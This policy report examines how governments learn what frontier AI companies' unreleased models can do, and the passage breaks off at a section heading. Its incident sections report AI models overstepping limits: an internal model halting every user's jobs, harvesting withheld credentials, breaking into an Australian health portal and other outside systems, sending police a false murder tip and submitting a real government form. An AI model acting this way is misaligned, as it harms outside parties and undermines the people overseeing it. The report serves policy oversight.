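# How governments learn what frontier AI companies can do: voluntary disclosure, reporting requirements and insiders

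## What officials need to know and why companies know it first

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The leading ones include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their newest models can write software, carry out research tasks and find security flaws, and the company that builds a model measures these abilities before anyone outside can try it. Governments depend on what companies tell them voluntarily, on laws that require companies to report, and on people who work inside the companies to learn what the newest models can do. A channel is any regular route by which this information reaches a government.

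Three public bodies appear repeatedly in this report as recipients of information about frontier AI. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was originally called the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

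### From training to release

A company knows a good deal about a model before the model exists. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that the company has already planned when training will start and end, how much computing it will use and what data will go in, and that it should have a forecast of how capable the model will be. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, followed by post-training, in which the company shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them. They also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards and so show what the model can do without them.

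The company next deploys the model internally, which means staff use it for the company's own work. It then releases the model to the public or to chosen customers, usually with a system card, the document in which it reports its capability and safety tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the time between internal deployment and release at weeks or months.

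Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on April 7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early results in training were strong enough that the company, for the first time, held a model back for a 24-hour review before giving it to staff at large. Reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments and found no sign that the model was pursuing coherent aims of its own against its developers' wishes. Testing also showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

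The review missed the worst of the model's behaviour. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked for one evaluation job to be stopped, the model stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite a warning to be careful. In other cases it searched computer memory and obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. The behaviour was rare and appeared in long working sessions that the company's automated tests could not reproduce well, so an outside examiner with a day or two of access would probably have missed it too.

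In a similar case, OpenAI had preliminary evidence on August 7 that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" cyber capability, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The company uses that term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra launched on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the launch to add safety testing. For almost four weeks, the company held evidence clearly relevant to national security about a model the public could not yet use.

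### What an official might want to know

| Information | What the company holds | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | Test results, including those for versions without safeguards | Whether to run further tests, and whom to warn so that they can patch software or prepare a response |
| Pace of progress | Dates, size and expected results of coming training runs | How soon testers, rules and public services must be ready |
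| Speed-up of the company's own research | Staff use of AI agents, research output, share of computing that goes to internal work | Whether and when to restrain development |
| Safety failures | Records of incidents in training and internal use | Which safeguards to require, and whether to press for a pause |
| Security | Protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Whether intelligence and cyber agencies should help defend the company |
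| Computing resources | Size, location and use of data centres | Which companies a law covers, and what a limit on one model would achieve |

The main benefit of knowing about capabilities and pace is advance notice. Belfield recalls that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's public announcement, which left them reacting. If they know the dates in advance, a testing body can keep staff free, and cyber agencies, police forces and schools can prepare. Officials can also compare a forecast of a model's capabilities with its computing, data and training time, which together roughly predict how capable it should be. If the forecast doesn't fit, they have a reason to ask questions.

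The effect of AI on a company's own research is much harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks, the standard tests on which outsiders compare models, cannot reveal it, and offers internal figures instead. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. OpenAI uses a different measure: by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Neither company's figures convert neatly into a rate of progress, and an official who wanted to compare them would need the underlying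 data.

Figures for total computing use can also mislead. After the August finding, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the training workloads the company analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A government considering a limit on one dangerous model would want to know where the computing power would go instead, and only the company can see that.

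Safety and security failures overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published when it released Astra, described stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies for the company's internal work on such models. Counter-espionage officials would have reason to ask about those protections well before a launch, because anyone who stole the weights in August would have had the model before OpenAI's customers did.

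### Why internal deployment widens the gap

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is more useful to officials because a model on sale to the public may run inside the company with fewer safeguards and with permission to change code and launch training runs.

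Releasing a model produces evidence about it whether or not the company cooperates. Customers complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors measure themselves against it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use generates none of these signals, and that information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. In one small example, an OpenAI chart showed spending on AI agents per researcher climbing steeply in late July, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff had gained access to Astra then.

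Outsiders do get some signs of what unreleased models can do, through leaks and through results that a company decides to show, but officials cannot plan around either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of that report, *'Stop training new models'*, described the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. The same month, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with an unreleased version of Claude, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* noted.

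The gap between what companies and officials know may grow if companies stop releasing their strongest models. Yeni Şafak relayed that debate inside the two companies had come to include whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, while 20 percent expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees pointed to commercial pressure to release such models. One also described a company keeping its strongest model internal and selling cheaper ones trained from it.

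Kwon and Casper examined the rules in force or proposed at the start of 2026 in California, New York, the European Union and the US Congress, and found three gaps:

- **Scope.** Laws that grew out of product regulation attach most duties to the moment a product reaches the market. The California and New York statutes do mention models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The federal bill defined deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment could not touch a model that never left.
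- **Timing.** Rules assume a stable product that someone can assess at a fixed point, whereas staff may retrain an internal model daily and connect it to new tools. A model assessed in January could be substantially different by March without triggering any new disclosure, if the company judged each single change to be immaterial.
- **Information asymmetry.** A regulator usually has to establish that a company or model falls under the law before it can demand documents, and the facts that would establish it are in those documents.

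The third of these is the most serious. A legislature can define "extensively" and require reports more often than California's quarterly summaries, which are further apart than the six weeks Mythos Preview spent in internal use. But the regulator would still have to rely on the company's word about which systems exist.

### The argument over government visibility

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, set three goals for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The first is to make the people who must respond to risks aware of them. The second is to improve industry practice, since companies can learn from each other's failures and tend to take more care when outsiders will read the results. The third is to give regulators visibility, so that officials can write rules that fit the technology and act on dangers that a state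 is best placed to handle, such as new cyber or biological capabilities.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the more urgent argument that governments may one day conclude that they must restrain AI development, and that they need to know when. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Restraint is therefore far easier before a dangerous model exists. At a minimum, Barnett calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for employees who speak up.

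Much of that urgency depends on accepting that AI could become catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also acknowledges that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and that benchmark scores translate poorly into levels of risk. Reports made early enough to prevent a dangerous model would therefore be forecasts. The narrower case doesn't depend on accepting catastrophic risk. Mythos Preview and Astra could both break into well-protected software, and defenders benefit from warning whatever one thinks about the long run.

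Disclosure can also expose companies' trade secrets. Release dates, cost structures and datasets are valuable to competitors, and Kwon and Casper accept that information held by governments can leak through security breaches or be released under transparency laws. Charnock and colleagues warn that making some information public could also do harm. News that one company is shifting computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same, and details of safeguards could help people, or misaligned models, evade them. Cost is a weaker objection because, as Belfield observes, companies already hold most of the information and documenting it costs a small fraction of a training run. Charnock and colleagues allow, however, that repeating the most demanding tests on internal models could be a burden.

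Liability is a harder problem because, as Kolt and colleagues note, a duty to hand over safety test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously, and then nobody has the information. They suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith.

The usual response to worries about secrecy is to give the public summaries and regulators the sensitive details. This works reasonably well for trade secrets but does nothing to stop the recipient from misusing the information, a risk that Kolt and colleagues list but barely discuss. A government that hears early about a model able to penetrate foreign networks could also use that model, and confidential reporting leaves few outsiders able to see what the government does with the knowledge.

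### The channels and four questions

Governments learn about frontier AI from the system cards and safety policies that companies publish voluntarily, and government bodies examine some models before release. Laws require developers to report certain facts and incidents, and some authorities can demand documents. Employees sometimes go to the authorities. People with security clearances, whom the government has approved to receive classified information, can also share knowledge between companies and the state, as can people who change jobs between the two. Outside evaluators or government inspectors can also work inside a company.

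To judge any of these channels, it helps to ask who chooses what is disclosed, when the information arrives, whether it covers unreleased models, and whether the recipient can check it. OpenAI's account of its research, for instance, gives unusual detail about internal use. But OpenAI chose the figures, published them three days after Astra's launch, and did not release the records a reader would need to verify them.

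## What the companies publish and promise

An official who wants to know what a frontier model can do usually starts with what its developer has published. Besides a system card for each model, developers usually publish a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities they look for, what they will do if they find them, and who decides. They also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from several models together, and incident posts, which describe something that went wrong. Officials can read these documents even in countries with no legal power over the company, but the company decides what goes into them.

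### What the documents reveal

Officials can learn a lot from disclosures like the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which frankly describes the model's hacking ability and its misbehaviour during internal use. The card is less useful for comparing models or checking the company's work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the name of one capability score. It had calculated the score with its own internal version of the ECI, an index that combines many benchmark results, and readers could have confused it with the public leaderboard. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's count of a "few dozen" incidents, because the company holds the records.

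A test result can also mislead if readers don't know which version of the model the company tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that officials need results both for the model without safeguards and for the version that customers get. The first set shows what a thief, or a user who defeats the safeguards, could do with the model, and the second shows how well the safeguards hold. A model that can carry out dangerous requests but refuses them all may be acceptable as a monitored online service but very dangerous if anyone can download it. If the model can't carry out such requests, weak refusals do little harm for now, but they are a bad sign for its successor.

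In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's card for its o1 model gave results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version but did not explain how often it still refused, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Meta summarized its findings on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published no safety evaluation in its card for V3. Those models are long out of date, but the question of which version a company tested applies to any new card.

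Risk reports are the best public source on unreleased models. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and published their assessment with a review by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. By August 2026 the company's reports also covered models that the public could not use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, highlights two of them, one "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and meant only for internal use. The commentary also lists lapses, including AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. An official who relied on system cards alone would probably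 have missed both the internal model and the unmonitored agents.

The companies redact parts of these reports. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its technical staff could read the redacted passages, that some outside reviewers would too, and that it would ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, so it decides whether any of them work for a government.

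Companies' posts about incidents appear quickly but can be incomplete. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic posted on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and broke into a real organisation's systems. The company warned that details might change. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reported that Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine. That break-in happened in January, so an official who took the July post as a full count would have missed it.

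### Promises to inform governments

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to share information with governments and with each other about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to bypass safeguards. They also promised to report publicly on capabilities and safety. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies complied.

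In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance using public evidence. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text, and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored zero on an indicator if it had published nothing that showed compliance, even if it had complied in private.

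The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did much better at publishing their models' capabilities than at showing that they shared information with governments.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
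| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 |

A company satisfied the government indicator only if it shared something that was not already public. Wang and colleagues did not count testimony to Congress, sales to government agencies, or membership of the consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, because both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. The agreements gave the institute a way to learn about those models, but the score does not measure how much it learned. Other companies may have briefed officials privately, and Wang and colleagues accept that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance. A member of Congress reading the same public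 record could not tell whether a company had given private briefings.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks, which led to longer documents than the previous set of promises had. They also agreed to give trusted recipients, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but only "as appropriate".

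*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of the resulting frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Most companies could therefore do a good deal better by adopting what their peers' frameworks already include.

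One criterion covers sharing information with government and with other companies, and seven of the 12 scored 25 percent or less on it. The wording of the frameworks varied widely:

- **Anthropic (90 percent)** promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's ASL-2 standard, its ordinary level of safeguards at the time.
- **G42 (90 percent)**, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised more detailed information to that country's government.
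- **Google DeepMind (50 percent)**, Google's AI laboratory, was "aiming" to inform appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its capability thresholds and posed a material risk to overall public safety.
- **OpenAI (10 percent)** mentioned working with government but did not specify what it would share.

Google would itself decide whether a model had reached the threshold, whether the risk was material and which authorities were appropriate, so it could keep that promise without telling anyone. In its February 2025 framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", but by August it had changed the wording to say only that it "may" do so.

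OpenAI did well in one study and badly in the other because it had signed a testing agreement but had not written a comparable duty into its framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do more or less than their frameworks promise. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. While the assessment was under way, Anthropic released a third version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it explained the decision at length. Some laws now refer to these frameworks, so the wording matters more than it did in Seoul.

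### The 2026 Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026). The agreement is 308 words long. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", which work as follows:

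1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
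4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

None of these layers sends information to the government, and the reports go to the company's own board. The external auditor could be a valuable source for officials, but the Accord does not require the auditor to tell them anything. Because the first layer covers training, a company that follows it will collect much of what a government would want to know about unreleased models, and at the right time, but does not have to share any of it with the government.

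The Accord therefore promises governments less information than the 2023 commitments did. Sarah Myers West, a former senior AI adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the earlier commitments, unlike the Accord, included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The White House did not directly answer the news agency's questions about how it would monitor compliance. The signatories accepted that legislation might eventually follow, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the agreement only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

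Ten days after the signing, Anthropic disclosed that its models had interfered with government websites. The White House responded that notifying the government was "not optional" and a national security obligation, but the four layers contain no such obligation.

### Two incidents that governments learned of late

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. In July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia. Neither incident caused much direct harm, but both left a clear record of when the company involved knew and when it told the authorities.

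| | Australian health portal | Philadelphia police website |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June 18 | July 18 |
| Company discovers it | Mid-August | September 28 |
| Company tells the authority | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time from incident to notification | 84 days | 81 days |
| First public disclosure | September 23, by the prime minister | Shortly before October 9, by the police |

OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into the reporting system behind a page of Medicare statistics and reached internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The company's models had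 also accessed systems at three other public bodies. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old training and evaluation records after a separate breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI reported the breach in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on September 11. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence service, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York the next day. OpenAI published an apology on September 29, saying it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies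 a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The site's spam filter caught the message, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police released their own account "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability", before a report Anthropic planned for October 9. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

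Most of the delay in both cases came before the company knew anything had happened. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine to report it. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Australian breach and about four more to report it. A stricter promise to notify governments would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. Faster detection would require the company to monitor its models better or the affected agency to notice the activity itself. The Australian authorities are investigating why their own systems did not detect it. Australia then took another 12 days to contact OpenAI after receiving the email, which suggests that governments need a staffed point of contact for this kind of notice.

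Anthropic's October report also described an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form when it was supposed to be using a practice copy. Anthropic briefed the White House and told each agency involved, but withheld most of the organisations' names at their request, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Officials elsewhere who wanted to know whether similar systems were exposed would have had to ask the company or the White House.

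### Why companies overstate and withhold

Customers and investors reward companies for impressive models. All 16 companies in the study of the White House commitments reported capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A warning about danger can also impress customers and investors, because a model that could threaten national security must be very capable. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must warn investors about risks in a prospectus, however, so that warning alone is weak evidence of exaggeration. Some critics told the Associated Press that public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development seemed designed to please investors before the companies' stock market listings.

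Companies have reasons to stay quiet about failures, which can damage their reputations, bring lawsuits and help rivals. OpenAI at first chose not to disclose some incidents involving its agents, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official should therefore be most sceptical of claims that help sell a product and of long silences about failures. A detailed admission that hurts the company is more believable, though it may leave out worse cases.

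There is a good case for leaving disclosure voluntary. Companies can publish within days of an incident, while a legislature may need years to decide what they must report. Anthropic posted an account of three break-ins nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and urged other companies to run similar reviews. Voluntary reports can also improve quickly. Within ten months, Anthropic's risk reports went from a pilot covering deployed models to covering a model used only internally. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, follow a common standard across countries, and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk.

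Candour may be the most valuable part of voluntary disclosure. Few lawyers would encourage a client to publish a list of its model's misbehaviour if every entry could lead to a fine. But disclosing voluntarily doesn't remove legal risk. A nonprofit sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI calls the case meritless. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if an organisation hacked by an AI agent files a criminal complaint. Companies will probably become less candid if their posts are regularly used as evidence in court.

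What officials learn from voluntary disclosure also depends on which companies choose to disclose. Officials know most about Anthropic and OpenAI partly because those two publish the most. A company that has posted nothing about incidents may still have had some.

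## Government testing of models before release

Pre-release testing lets officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on the company's account of it. CAISI does this in the United States and UK AISI does it in Britain. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so the company decides which models officials see and, for the most part, when they see them.

### From agreement to findings

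In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI access to their major new models before and after public release. SC Magazine reported that CAISI would assess the models' capabilities and risks and advise the companies on making them safer. Anthropic had already let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and UK AISI had shared its results with its American counterpart. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Neither announcement mentioned Meta or Nvidia, though both companies develop frontier models.

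NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes these agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Some testing can take place in classified environments, where evaluators can check a model's answers against secret information. Officials learn about the state of AI from the findings, and the company can use them to improve its product but is not required to.

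By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that their developers had not released. The count is hard to interpret because it appears to include tests done after release and NIST did not break it down by company or model.

Few outsiders can judge CAISI's work, since the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. UK AISI still publishes, and its "Zero Energy" test illustrates what an evaluation involves. The institute spent five months building a simulated computer network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, and the designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research area without human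 help.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

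The test differed from a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Real companies also often rely on cloud services, which the simulation lacked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But officials could learn from the result that an attack requiring original security research now costs a few hundred dollars, at least against an undefended simulation of a company's network. A system card could not establish this as convincingly, because the company would have designed and marked the test itself.

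### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. It has four main parts:

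- **Classified benchmarking.** The agencies develop a secret process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
- **Early access.** A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
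- **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
- **No licensing.** Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. This helps defenders, who could start fixing weaknesses before even a small group of companies has the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so offering access for two days would still fit the wording. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article also cited reports that an early, unsigned version would have made the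 review mandatory.

The order also has little effect on models that a company keeps for itself. A developer may ask about any model under development, but the access period counts back from a planned release, so without one there is no date to count from. The definition is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also capable at hacking. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, so the two arrangements complement each other, although the order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

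The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The government may ask participating companies more searching questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to attack it. If the companies answer, the review could be more informative than the tests alone.

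### The secret framework

The administration had finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of when it might. Outsiders could not tell which standards the government was applying or whether companies were disclosing new breakthroughs. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed it, calling the process "productive".

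*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) relays leaked details of the framework, which Axios got from three people with knowledge of it. The review covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and exempts open-source ones. Submitted models are kept in secure computing environments, where a number of administration officials can use them, while the company's own employees face limits on using them for 30 days. If this last detail is right, the review would restrict internal deployment as well as release, but only after the company had submitted the model, which staff could already have been using for weeks.

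The exemption for open-source models is odd on security grounds. A developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it, so early warning would matter more than for a model that runs only on a company's servers. The government may have exempted open models because it could do little about them, since many of the leading ones come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

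### How voluntary the review is

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Bloomberg, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In practice the public lost access altogether, perhaps because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the shutdown lasted 19 days, and customers who had built services on the models got no warning.

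On June 26, while those models were still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for broad release. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described officials as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. By early August, about 100 organisations had early access, and De Mooy could find no published criteria for choosing them.

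Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made the same argument on the day GPT-5.6 appeared. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

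Legally, they are describing pressure more than a permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not have created a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The order invokes no such statute. However, the Commerce Department did not need section 3 to act against Anthropic because it could use export controls, and any developer considering refusing a review knows this. Both interventions also came before the framework was ready, so they show what the government was willing to do without settled rules and are weaker evidence of how it has behaved since August.

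There is a reasonable case for the interventions themselves. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It objects mainly to the secrecy and to the administration's record with Anthropic. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation the company is fighting in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that government involvement in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

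This kind of pressure probably increases the number of models that officials get to test, but it may also make companies more guarded about what they volunteer alongside those models. A developer that saw a competitor's product become unavailable for 19 days has a reason to submit its next model and an equally good reason to present it in the best light. It also has a new reason to keep a very capable model for internal use, where the 30-day window and a ban on foreign customers would have little effect.

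### Britain's access and the American request

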